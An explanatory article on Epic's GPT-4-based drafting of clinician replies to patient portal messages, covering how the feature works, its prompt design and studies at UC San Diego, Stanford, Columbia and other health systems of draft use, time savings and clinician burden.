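# GPT-4 in Epic: AI drafts of replies to patient messages, and what studies of them found

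## How GPT-4 was built into Epic to draft replies to patients

Epic Systems, a company in Verona, Wisconsin, is the largest American supplier of electronic health records. In April 2023 Epic and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts replies to the messages patients send their doctors. Epic's software passes a message to a language model made by OpenAI, which writes the draft. The first version used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The doctor can edit the draft and send it, or ignore it and write from scratch.

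An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a health system keeps patients' records and clinicians do their paperwork. "Clinicians" here means everyone on a care team who answers patients, including nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians and advanced practice providers (mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Patients can see their record and write to their care team through a patient portal, a website or app that Epic calls MyChart. Their messages arrive in the In Basket, the Epic inbox where clinicians read and answer them.

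### The growth in messages

Patients sent an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%, according to HealthDay's *Patient Portals Now Routine Part of Health Care* (2026). The figures come from a research letter that JAMA published in June 2026, for which Jane Long and colleagues at New York University analysed 140 million patient records from Epic. Epic's expansion does not explain the rise, because the figures are per patient. The number of people with an active Epic record also grew, from 94 million to 140 million, so the total number of messages rose even faster.

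Messages mostly added to clinicians' phone calls and office visits instead of replacing them. NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare* reports that phone calls fell by only 6% over the same years, and that office visits returned to between two and three per patient per year. Messages first jumped with the pandemic. In a study of more than 280,700 outpatient physicians, described in the American Medical Association article *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, primary care physicians received about 10 medical advice messages a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020. Their weekly calls also rose, from 18 to 24.

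The growth has not levelled off everywhere. Patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta sent 172,530 requests for medical advice through the portal in December 2023 and 268,087 in December 2025. These counts come from *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, a conference talk by one of Emory's directors of patient care services (Snider, 2026).

Clinicians answer these messages between appointments or after hours, and researchers have linked the work to burnout. Before language models, health systems tried charging patients fees, giving physicians templates for common replies, and having other staff sort the messages first.

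### The April 2023 announcement

Microsoft and Epic announced on 17 April 2023 that Epic would connect its EHR to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives organisations access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2023). They planned to use the service to draft replies to patients and to let users ask questions in ordinary English in SlicerDicer, Epic's reporting tool. UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Madison, Wisconsin, and Stanford Health Care were among the first organisations to start deploying the drafting feature. The announcement mentioned GPT-4 by name only in connection with SlicerDicer.

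Much of the announcement was about money and staff. About half of American hospitals had finished 2022 with negative margins, and the companies presented the technology as a way to raise productivity. According to a footnote, Microsoft did not intend the Azure service as a medical device, for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for a professional's judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated it as a medical device, and the service's users were responsible for following the regulations.

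Christopher Longhurst, UC San Diego's chief medical officer and chief digital officer, estimated that messages to primary care physicians had risen three- to fourfold since the start of the pandemic, and said physicians could not keep answering them promptly while seeing patients all day. He had also just worked on a study, led by John Ayers of UC San Diego, that compared ChatGPT's answers to real health questions with physicians' answers. A panel of licensed health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time and rated them higher for quality and empathy, according to UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*. Longhurst told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft's AI integration*, that he took the results to one of Epic's leaders, who was interested, and that UC San Diego then joined the pilot.

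The study was a fair reason to try the idea, though it tested something easier than answering In Basket messages. Its questions came from patients online, while a portal message comes from a patient with a chart, a medication list and a history with the person replying. A warm, thorough answer can still be wrong for that patient. Longhurst read the result mainly as evidence about time. He thought a doctor could be as empathetic as a chatbot, but said of doctors, "They just don't always have the time."

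### From message to draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the early system. It describes the version that Stanford clinicians used in July and August 2023.

Stanford excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or were sent by a proxy, meaning someone who writes on the patient's behalf, such as a parent. If her message qualifies, Stanford's system routes it to Epic, where a first model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Epic chose this smaller OpenAI model for the sorting to save money and computing power. A question about a tablet should go under medications.

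The category determines the prompt, which is the text that a language model receives and responds to. Epic's system assembles the prompt from

- instructions for that category of message;
- the patient's message;
- selected fields from the record, such as her name, age, allergies and the clinic department;
- the note from her last clinic visit.

GPT-4 writes the draft from this text. When a clinician opens the message in the In Basket, they also see the draft and two buttons. "Start with Draft" opens a reply containing GPT-4's text, and "Start Blank Reply" opens an empty one.

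*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that at UC San Diego, which used the same four types of message, a draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message. On one day in January 2024, drafts took 55 seconds on average and 220 seconds at most. If a draft wasn't ready within four minutes, the request timed out and the physician saw the message without one.

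Drafts were available for 9,621 (75%) of the 12,844 messages that Stanford's clinicians answered during the pilot. Another 20% had no draft because of the exclusions, and the remaining 5% had none because of technical limits. For example, there was too little computing power at that moment, or the text was longer than the model could accept. The exclusions ruled out patients who write in another language and those who depend on a relative to write for them.

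Health systems can change the wording of the instructions, which matters a good deal. When Emory set up the feature in July 2024, the starting prompt included the line "Simply respond with a request that the patient schedule an appointment." Emory's team of physicians, nurses and informatics staff deleted that line and two similar ones. Instructions of this kind may explain why some UC San Diego physicians had complained that their drafts pushed appointments too much. The Emory team also told the model to keep any explanation of symptoms or a diagnosis very brief and to leave a "***" there for the clinician to fill in. One of Emory's stated goals was to prevent the AI from diagnosing or prescribing.

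### What follows from this design

GPT-4 worked from a small part of the record. If a specialist had changed the patient's dose two visits earlier and the latest note did not repeat it, the change might not be in the prompt, and GPT-4 could not look it up. The prompt also left out phone calls with the pharmacy and conversations in the corridor. Some hospitals have since built their own systems that can retrieve more from the local record, and *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) tests two of them against Epic's drafts.

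Patients often raise several matters in one message, but the 2023 scheme sorted each message into a single category and so used the prompt for only one of them.

Emory's prompt instructs the model to write as an experienced provider in the department who knows the patient well. The drafts are therefore in the first person and can commit the clinician to tasks. In one example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, GPT-4's draft included an offer to write a new prescription, a promise to add a vaccination to the patient's chart and the words "I will review your records". GPT-4 could do none of this, so a physician who sent the draft unchanged would have taken on each of those tasks, perhaps without noticing. The physician in this case kept the pleasantries and rewrote most of the rest.

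The main safeguard is that a clinician has to choose the draft and then send the reply. A manager of the Epic system shared by BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis told WashU, "There is no automation without clinician approval." UC San Diego's leaders called this human step critical because GPT can produce inaccurate answers, and they had a label added to the replies to tell patients about the AI. Busy clinicians, whose workload the feature is supposed to reduce, are therefore responsible for catching its mistakes.

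Emory gives clinicians access only after they complete a training course, pass a quiz and attest that they understand the AI's limitations. When a message mentions symptoms that need investigation, Emory's policy is to try to reach the patient by phone, whether or not there is a draft.

### The feature in 2026

Epic first called the feature Augmented Response Technology, or ART. It now uses the name "Art" for its AI for clinicians in general, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Besides drafting replies, Art summarises charts before visits and drafts visit notes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). At Memorial Hermann in Houston, it also drafts notes that explain test results to patients in plain language, as Memorial Hermann (2026) announced in September.

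At least one large deployment no longer uses GPT-4. According to Snider's timeline, Emory tested the feature on GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 in the summer of 2024, moved to GPT-4o around the launch that September, then to GPT-4.1 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Other health systems may have switched at other times, but these changes are a good reason not to treat results from 2023 as a description of the current tool.

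Newer models fixed some problems with the drafts and introduced others. Emory found GPT-4.1 more relevant and less robotic than GPT-4o, which had sometimes returned a draft containing only the "***" marker. GPT-5.1's drafts were long, used lists unnecessarily, invited further discussion and warned patients about what to do if their symptoms got worse. New prompt instructions now tell the model to be brief and to leave out precautionary advice about urgent care unless another instruction asks for it. Leaving out that advice makes the messages tidier, but a clinician who wants such a warning will usually have to remember to add it.

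Since May 2025 Emory has used a version that sorts messages into 16 categories instead of four, and one message can belong to several. Each category has its own "snippets", short instructions or pieces of data that the system adds to the prompt. For a question about adjusting a medicine in light of a test result, the system now adds the snippets for both medication and results. Mount Sinai in Miami, where about 30% of patients prefer Spanish, began working with Epic on a Spanish version in December 2024, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Not ‘built in a vacuum’*.

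On 1 September 2026, OpenAI also introduced a connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for health organisations. In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), the chief executive of UCSF Health confirmed that UCSF is a pilot partner. UCSF's tool, ChartGPT, is separate from the reply drafts, and UCSF is testing whether it makes reviewing a patient's chart faster and easier.

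It is harder to establish how many clinicians use the drafts today. In August 2024, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that 150 health systems and medical groups were using the feature and that it was producing one million drafts a month, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting* reported. A month later, The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024) put the number of users at about 15,000 doctors and assistants. Epic has since said that over 85% of its customers use Epic AI, but that figure covers every AI feature it sells, so it gives only a loose upper bound for this one. BJC and Washington University have opened the feature to all their outpatient providers and report thousands of drafts a month in a system that receives more than five million patient messages a year. All of these counts measure access or drafts generated, and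 a clinician may glance at a draft and click "Start Blank Reply" instead of using it.

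## The 2023 pilots at UC San Diego and Stanford

UC San Diego and Stanford both tested Epic's drafts in the summer of 2023 and published their results the following spring. On average, the drafts saved no measurable time at either place. Stanford's clinicians still said their work felt much less demanding, and leaders at both institutions presented this kind of relief as a main benefit.

### UC San Diego's waiting list

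Tai-Seale and colleagues invited the 122 attending physicians in family medicine and general internal medicine to take part, and 52 volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to receive drafts immediately and 27 to receive them three weeks later. The other 70 physicians never had the feature and served as controls. The study covered 10,679 replies over nine weeks: three before anyone had drafts, three in which only the immediate group had them, and three in which both groups did.

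For three weeks, the waiting list let the researchers compare physicians who had the feature with equally willing physicians who didn't, and every volunteer eventually got it. People may change their habits when they know a new tool is coming, and the 70 controls guarded against this.

The times came from Epic's access log. Read time runs from opening a patient's message to starting a reply, so it includes reading the draft. Reply time runs from starting the reply to sending it. The analysis counted every reply from physicians with access to the drafts, whether or not they used them, and adjusted for each physician's usual speed and for changes over time that affected everyone.

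Read time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase, so chance could explain the decrease. Replies became 17.9% longer.

These percentages amount to a few seconds. Before the pilot, the volunteers' median read time was about 26 seconds and their median reply time about 70 seconds, so physicians with drafts spent roughly 6 seconds more reading and 4 seconds less writing. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians spent the extra time reading two texts instead of one, and perhaps checking the draft for things GPT-4 had made up.

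In the immediate group, median reply time fell from 70 to 60 seconds in the first three weeks with drafts. Over the same three weeks, it also fell from 71 to 64 seconds among the physicians who were still waiting for drafts. A before-and-after comparison of the immediate group alone would have attributed the whole 10-second drop to GPT-4.

The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a 20% saving in reply time. The result makes a saving that large unlikely, but one of 5% or 10% is still possible. A 20% saving would have freed only about three minutes of a physician's week, because the study covered about ten replies per physician per week and a fifth of the time spent on a typical reply is about 19 seconds. Tai-Seale said in UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* (2024) that physicians receive about 200 messages a week, so most of their inbox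 work was apparently outside these replies.

Christopher Longhurst, the study's senior author, said in the same announcement that longer messages suggest higher quality. That is a weak inference from an increase of about 40 to 50 characters, or eight or nine words. UC San Diego added a label about the AI to replies that began from a draft, and the label has nearly 80 characters before the physician's name. Tai-Seale and colleagues counted the characters in each reply but did not say whether they excluded the label. If they included it, it could account for much of the increase.

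### One draft and what the physician did with it

In one of the paper's examples, a patient had written about a knee that had stopped hurting and an elbow that hurt. GPT-4's draft had 103 words. It

- expressed pleasure that the knee had improved;
- raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, to decide at an appointment the patient already had;
- informed the patient that no test results were available yet and where to find them later;
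- invited the patient to book an additional appointment for any other concerns.

The physician sent a 59-word reply. It kept GPT-4's sentence about the knee unchanged, but the physician cut almost everything else, including the test results and the second appointment. On the elbow, the physician explained that x-rays were unlikely to show much unless the patient had had a fall or an impact, and asked the patient to make or keep the appointment for a proper examination first.

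Tai-Seale and colleagues considered the suggestion of an x-ray or physical therapy to be clinical advice, which was outside the draft's scope. The physician's version was more cautious because it put the examination before any x-ray, and it told the patient why. The draft wasn't badly wrong, but a patient who received it might have arrived expecting an x-ray.

This physician read about 100 words to keep one 13-word sentence, and still had to do the medical thinking. Later research suggests that such edits are slow. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Scheduling edits were more frequent and took the most time in total.

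### How often Stanford's clinicians used the drafts

Stanford's pilot included more of the care team. Garcia and colleagues invited the attending physicians, advanced practice providers, nurses and clinical pharmacists in two divisions, primary care and gastroenterology and hepatology (digestive and liver disease), and let them opt out. The analysis covered 162 clinicians and compared five weeks with drafts (10 July to 13 August 2023) to five weeks before the pilot (29 May to 2 July). Stanford had no group working without drafts during the pilot.

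The main result was an average utilization rate of 20%. This rate is the share of replies with a draft available in which the clinician chose "Start with Draft". In primary care it ranged from 11% among nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists, with physicians and advanced practice providers at 15%. That division had only four nurses and eight pharmacists, so a few people's habits could change the rates for those two groups a lot.

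Garcia and colleagues got the 20% by calculating a rate for each clinician and then averaging the rates, so someone who answered three messages counts as much as someone who answered three hundred. If one doctor uses 1 of 2 drafts and another uses 10 of 100, their rates of 50% and 10% average 30%, although together they used 11 of 102 drafts, or about 11%.

At Stanford, the average clinician sent 59.4 replies for which a draft was available and started from the draft in 8.6 of them, or 14.5%. The gap between the average of clinicians' individual rates and the share of all available drafts used was widest for physicians and advanced practice providers in gastroenterology. Their individual rates averaged 24%, but they used an average of 1.1 of 12.9 available drafts, or about 9%. The division's ten nurses used about 45 drafts each, together nearly a third of all drafts used in the pilot.

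The 14.5% figure is a generous measure of how useful the drafts were, because it counts every click on "Start with Draft", even if the clinician then deletes most of the text. Garcia and colleagues thought 20% was remarkable after five weeks, because clinicians had received little training and GPT-4 had access to only a small part of the record.

Time did not change significantly at Stanford either. Mean read time rose by 6.7 seconds and mean write time, Stanford's name for reply time, by 5.1 seconds. The mean total time from opening the message to sending the reply rose by 11.8 seconds, from about 260 seconds before the pilot. These means are not comparable with UC San Diego's medians because a few very slow replies can pull a mean up. The spread between clinicians implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in total time from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost, so a large average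 saving is unlikely unless something else slowed clinicians down in the pilot weeks.

### Tone and appointments

Clinicians disagreed most about how the drafts sounded. In Stanford's survey, voice and tone drew the most comments, 14 negative and 10 positive. Some respondents found the drafts professional and clear, while others found them robotic. Of the 11 comments about length, 8 were negative.

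At UC San Diego, one physician liked the drafts' empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it". Another called the drafts "too nice and wordy" but said they sometimes gave good advice. Several wanted drafts in their own style. One physician used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to patients the physician did not know well needed less tailoring.

The drafts tended to recommend appointments. One UC San Diego physician found these suggestions often appropriate and said they took away the pressure to deal with everything through MyChart. For a colleague, a draft proposing a future appointment just created more work, because many patients at the colleague's clinic needed urgent help and had several illnesses as well as problems such as poverty or poor housing.

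Stanford also asked clinicians how likely they were to recommend the tool, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculated a net promoter score, which is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or lower. The overall score was 10. It was 71 among the seven pharmacists who responded and −60 among the five primary care nurses.

### Did the drafts relieve clinicians without saving them time?

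The evidence that the drafts eased the burden on clinicians comes mainly from Stanford, where 73 of the 162 clinicians completed a survey both before and after the pilot. Their average task load score, which measures how demanding they found their work, fell from 61.3 to 47.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Stanford adapted this measure from a NASA questionnaire. Their work exhaustion score, a four-question measure of burnout, fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Both falls were statistically significant.

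Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less taxing than writing, even when it takes as long. This is plausible, because a clinician who starts from a draft doesn't have to find an opening sentence or turn medical reasoning into plain language. One respondent described the second task as "cognitive work that I hadn't ever realized I was doing". Tai-Seale similarly said that AI could help UC San Diego's physicians break "writer's block".

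But if editing instead of writing caused the relief, the clinicians who used more drafts should generally have felt more of it. The table compares draft use and task load in each group. The use figures cover everyone in the pilot, while the task load scores cover only those who completed both surveys.

| Stanford group | Drafts used per clinician | Task load before | Task load after |
|---|---|---|---|
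| Primary care physicians and advanced practice providers | 9.9 | 59.1 | 50.8 |
| Primary care nurses | 5.0 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Primary care clinical pharmacists | 5.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers | 1.1 | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 45.0 | 63.7 | 42.8 |

The explanation fits the gastroenterology nurses, who used the most drafts and whose score fell by 21 points. The pharmacists received few messages, but it fits them too if they are judged by their utilization rate. But the gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers used about one draft each in five weeks, and their score still fell by 16 points, twice as much as in the corresponding primary care group. Editing so few drafts can hardly have made their job that much easier, and they didn't much like the tool either, giving it a net promoter score of −19.

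Perhaps the gastroenterologists who answered the surveys used more drafts than their colleagues, or benefited from reading drafts they didn't click on. It is at least as likely that part of the drop had nothing to do with the drafts. Clinics may have been quieter later in the summer. Garcia and colleagues mention the novelty of the tool and the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave or answer differently because they know someone is studying them. More than half of the clinicians did not complete both surveys, and those who found the drafts useless may have been less likely to do so. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate these influences from the effect of the drafts.

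Longhurst said in UC San Diego's announcement that the drafts had "lowered cognitive burden", but the published study contains no burden score. It reports how likely physicians were to recommend the drafts and why, based on surveys that 15 to 21 physicians answered each time. Some described relief, while others described extra editing. All of them had volunteered to try the tool. Before the pilot, the volunteers' median reply time was about 70 seconds, compared with 58 for the control group, so they may have had more reason to want help. Stanford did measure burden, but without a control group.

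Clinicians' impressions of how long replies take are not a reliable substitute for either measure. Of the 13 comments about time in Stanford's survey, 12 were positive, although the access log showed no saving. The pharmacists agreed more strongly than any other group that the drafts saved time, but in the log their replies took an average of 54 seconds longer during the pilot. With eight pharmacists, that increase may well be chance, but it does not support their impression. A task can feel quicker because it has become easier, which would be a real benefit but also a reason not to use clinicians' estimates to calculate how much staff time a hospital will save.

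In Armitage (2024), *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine*, Garcia said that the effect on burden was already positive and that Stanford planned to give the tool to more clinicians within months. Marlene Millen, a co-author of the UC San Diego study, said she was surprised that the drafts had not saved doctors time, but thought they might still help prevent burnout.

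A later Dutch study found a similar trade-off between reading and writing time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covered University Medical Center Groningen, which used GPT-4 through Epic in 2024. It compared replies started from blank with replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording. Clinicians who kept that much spent longer before starting (a median of 53 seconds against 34) and less time writing (74 against 88). The total was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The researchers suggested that starting from a draft may take less mental effort, but they did not measure it.

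Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, examined 23 studies and found reports of less burden but no strong evidence of time savings. They judged that Stanford's study met all five of their quality criteria and UC San Diego's met four. The criteria differ by type of study, so Stanford's higher rating does not make its before-and-after comparison better evidence of cause than a randomized one. Hu and colleagues also noted that few researchers had studied why clinicians who praise the drafts use so few of them.

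## Use, speed and editing in later deployments

In most later deployments, clinicians still left the great majority of drafts unused. Replies that started from a draft were often quicker than the others, but this is weaker evidence that drafts save time than it seems, because clinicians choose which drafts to use. At Columbia University Irving Medical Center, the site of the largest study, patients waited longer for replies overall after the feature was introduced.

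### Do better prompts raise use?

UW Health tried to get more out of the feature by rewriting the prompt. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, followed 27 physicians there from April to December 2023. For the first four months GPT-4 worked from a prompt that UW Health's informatics staff had written. The researchers then replaced it with one they had built in four steps:

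1. They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase an expert's prompt 20 times.
2. They kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text.
3. They added three to five examples of good replies.
4. They ran each version five times on test messages and chose the one whose output came closest to replies that experts had written.

With the new prompt, the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. But they used 549 of 3,723 drafts (14.7%), compared with 778 of 3,882 (20.0%) with the old prompt. Over both periods, they used 17.5%. A simple comparison showed no significant change in use, although a model that allowed for differences between physicians showed a decrease.

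Afshar and colleagues suggest that the physicians formed their opinions of the drafts in the first months and did not change their habits when the drafts got better. This is plausible, since someone who has stopped reading the drafts won't notice that they have improved. If correct, this explanation also weakens the evidence that the drafts improved, because physicians who ignore the drafts don't give them a thumbs-down either.

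Use rose to 35.8% between December 2023 and February 2024, when UW Health added 17 nurses and gave staff more training. Either change could explain the rise. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a utilization rate of only 12% across nine UCHealth clinics in Colorado. Nurses there liked the drafts far more than physicians and advanced practice providers did, with net promoter scores of 58 and −43 respectively. English and colleagues think physicians may receive the more complex messages, which are harder for GPT-4. Stanford's primary care nurses had disliked the drafts, however, so job title alone doesn't predict who will use them.

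UCHealth also revised its prompt during the study and added the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note. This worked well for a patient who wrote that her hot flashes had subsided. GPT-4's draft encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet that the note had suggested. When another patient reported a thin yellowish discharge from one nostril, the draft raised the possibility of a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain. The researchers thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in this one. GPT-4 had no information about the clinic's specialty, so better wording alone would not have helped much with that draft.

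As staff at NYU Langone Health in New York refined the prompts, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, studied 75 health professionals there between October 2023 and August 2024 and found an overall utilization rate of 19.4%. The study had no comparison group that kept using the old prompt, so part of the increase may come from growing familiarity with the tool. Physicians preferred short drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A single prompt can't satisfy both groups, and at the time of the Wisconsin study UW Health could set only one for its whole system.

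### How much of the draft reaches the patient

The highest rate of use comes from Groningen, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. But Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that in more than half of those replies, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft. Only 227 of all 919 replies, about a quarter, began from a draft and kept more than a tenth of its wording.

Clinicians took longest to answer when they started from a draft and then discarded it, with a median total time of 171 seconds, 14 more than when they started from a blank reply. Some of them may have clicked on the draft by mistake.

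Afshar and colleagues measured editing in Wisconsin by counting the character changes needed to turn each draft into the reply that was sent. Of the 1,327 drafts that physicians used, no more than 18 went out unchanged, and at most 704, or 53%, kept a similarity of at least two-thirds to the draft. The utilization rate was 17.5%, so at most about 9% of all drafts reached a patient with that much similarity. Editing was also nearly universal in the other live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

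### The cost of unused drafts

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that NYU Langone's staff had a median response time of 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. The 24-second difference is the 6.76% reduction in turnaround time that Mandal and colleagues report. Turnaround time usually runs from when a patient's message arrives to when the reply is sent, but a message can wait in an inbox for hours. Since both medians are under six minutes, they probably measure only the time someone was actively dealing with the message.

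Epic's system generated a draft for every message in the study, including the 80% that never received a reply. Some of those messages may have been thank-yous, and a nurse may have phoned other patients instead. Staff who opened these messages could still read the drafts. Mandal and colleagues estimated that reading the draft added 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message alone, as quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. They could not tell for certain whether staff had read or ignored a draft.

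By a rough calculation, this extra reading could easily cancel the saving. Of every 100 messages at NYU Langone, about 20 received a reply, and about 4 of those replies began from a draft. At 24 seconds each, these drafts saved 96 seconds. If a message takes 26 seconds to read, the median at UC San Diego before its pilot, reading the draft as well would add about 35 seconds. Reading three of the other 96 drafts would then take about 105 seconds, more than staff had saved.

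Clinicians probably skim or skip many drafts. Read time at UC San Diego rose by about a fifth, much less than if physicians had carefully read every draft.

The NYU researchers recommend generating drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians are likely to use them. Hospitals could also generate drafts only when a clinician asks for one. That would avoid the clutter, but at the speed UC San Diego recorded in January 2024, the clinician would wait almost a minute for each draft, nearly as long as a typical reply took to write.

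The time saved may also depend on who is replying. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a messaging pilot with 38% draft use in which response time fell by an average of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3. A hospital that mainly wants to relieve its physicians could therefore gain little from the tool, even if it helps support staff.

### Slower overall, faster with a draft

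The Columbia study covers 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Columbia introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which JAMA Network Open published in October 2026. Deployment was associated with an 8.6% increase in overall turnaround time, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

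Both figures can be true if clinicians used drafts for a minority of replies. If the average turnaround before deployment is set at 100, the 8.6% increase brings it to 108.6. If clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies, close to the rates at Stanford and NYU Langone, and the 29.5% figure compares replies with and without drafts in the same period, then replies with drafts averaged about 81 and the rest about 115.

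Turnaround fell from 100 to 81 for the messages where clinicians used the drafts, but the drafts may not be the reason, because those messages may have been quicker to answer anyway. Clinicians have good reason to use a draft about a routine form, which might need only a glance, and to ignore one about a new symptom in a patient with several illnesses, which needs thought and perhaps a look through the chart.

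The table shows an invented case in which the drafts help nobody. Easy messages already took 75 before deployment, and the others took 106. After deployment, every reply is 8.6% slower.

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Turnaround before drafts | Turnaround after drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy messages, answered from a draft | 20% | 75 | 81 |
| Other messages, answered without one | 80% | 106 | 115 |
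| All replies | 100% | 100 | 109 |

In the last column, replies with drafts arrived about 30% sooner, even though each took longer than it would have before. The real data could equally come from drafts that greatly sped up some replies while something else delayed the others. The two headline percentages fit either explanation. An analysis can adjust for a message's topic and length, but it is hard to adjust for everything a clinician notices when deciding whether a draft is worth using.

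Clinicians may also answer messages with a usable draft first, so those patients would hear back sooner and the others would wait longer. This would widen the gap between the two groups, but it would not by itself explain why the overall average rose.

Reading unused drafts probably explains only part of that rise. If patients waited five hours on average, 8.6% would be about 26 minutes, far longer than it takes to read a draft, though small delays add up when a clinician has a long queue. The Columbia study was observational, so changes in message volume or staffing over the two years could also account for some of the increase.

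NYU Langone's 6.76% figure has the same weakness, because it also compares replies clinicians chose to start from a draft with replies they chose to write themselves. UC San Diego's trial avoided this problem by comparing groups of physicians instead of used and unused drafts. A large hospital could better measure the effect on turnaround time by hiding the drafts for a random half of its messages and comparing the two halves.

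### Work in the evenings

Columbia's drafts did not reduce after-hours work overall, as the change of 0.61 percentage points was not statistically significant. Clinicians who used a draft were 3.67 percentage points less likely to reply after hours when patients asked about test results during the day, but 4.52 points more likely to do so when messages arrived outside working hours.

Yesil's explanation is that a ready-made draft makes it easier to finish daytime questions before leaving and to answer late messages from home. This may well be right, but clinicians also choose which messages to answer in the evening. A doctor who is already online might answer those with good drafts and leave the difficult ones for the morning. Drafts would then be associated with evening work without causing it. These results also changed with the definition of working hours, so they are less certain than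 the turnaround figures.

Patients welcome an answer the same evening, but hospitals that introduced the drafts to relieve burnout have reason to worry if clinicians end up answering more messages from home.

### Where the editing time goes

Frequent scheduling edits can take more time in total than slower clinical ones, as in the study that Xi summarises. For example, if 5 of 100 drafts each need a one-minute clinical correction and 30 each need a 20-second scheduling change, the clinical corrections take 5 minutes in total and the scheduling changes take 10.

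The scheduling edits look easier to prevent. Hospitals can remove instructions that encourage appointments, as Emory did, or give the model better information. Groningen's prompt, for example, included the patient's future appointments, which should make a draft less likely to tell someone to book a visit they already have. Clinical interpretation is harder to address because it depends on judgement and often on parts of the record that the model has not received. A hospital may also not want the model to attempt it at all.

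Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much clinicians would edit AI drafts by comparing the drafts with clinicians' own replies. The Dartmouth team tested three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, as well as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, but not Epic's drafts. For the main comparisons, paid clinicians wrote replies for the study, without the time pressure of a clinic. In an appendix, the team also compared drafts with 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients through the portal.

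Another language model compared each draft with the clinician's reply by checking whether the content of each sentence in the reply also appeared in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and draft content without a match in the reply counted as text to delete.

On 300 real patient messages, the small models' drafts contained on average 26% of the content of the clinicians' replies when the models had only basic instructions. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so a clinician who wanted exactly their own reply would have had to delete nearly all of the draft. The drafts did much better on broad themes, such as empathy or medical planning, covering 74% of those in the clinicians' replies.

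When the small models were trained on 144,000 past conversations, more of their draft content matched the clinicians' replies (15%, up from 7%), but the drafts covered less of what the clinicians wrote (16%, down from 26%). Clinicians would therefore have less to delete but more to add. Another method, which trained the models to prefer drafts that software agents had improved theme by theme, cut the estimated editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

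These figures probably overstate how much editing clinicians would do. Two doctors can answer the same message differently and both be right, and a busy doctor may accept a reasonable draft that isn't what they would have written. Nobody timed the edits. The small models are also much weaker than the GPT-5.1 that Emory now uses, so the percentages are a poor guide to Epic's current drafts.

The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information, such as whether their pain has been only in the lower back. A clinician can type a question like that in a few seconds, but first has to realise that the draft needs it.

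## Errors in the drafts, clinicians' review and disclosure to patients

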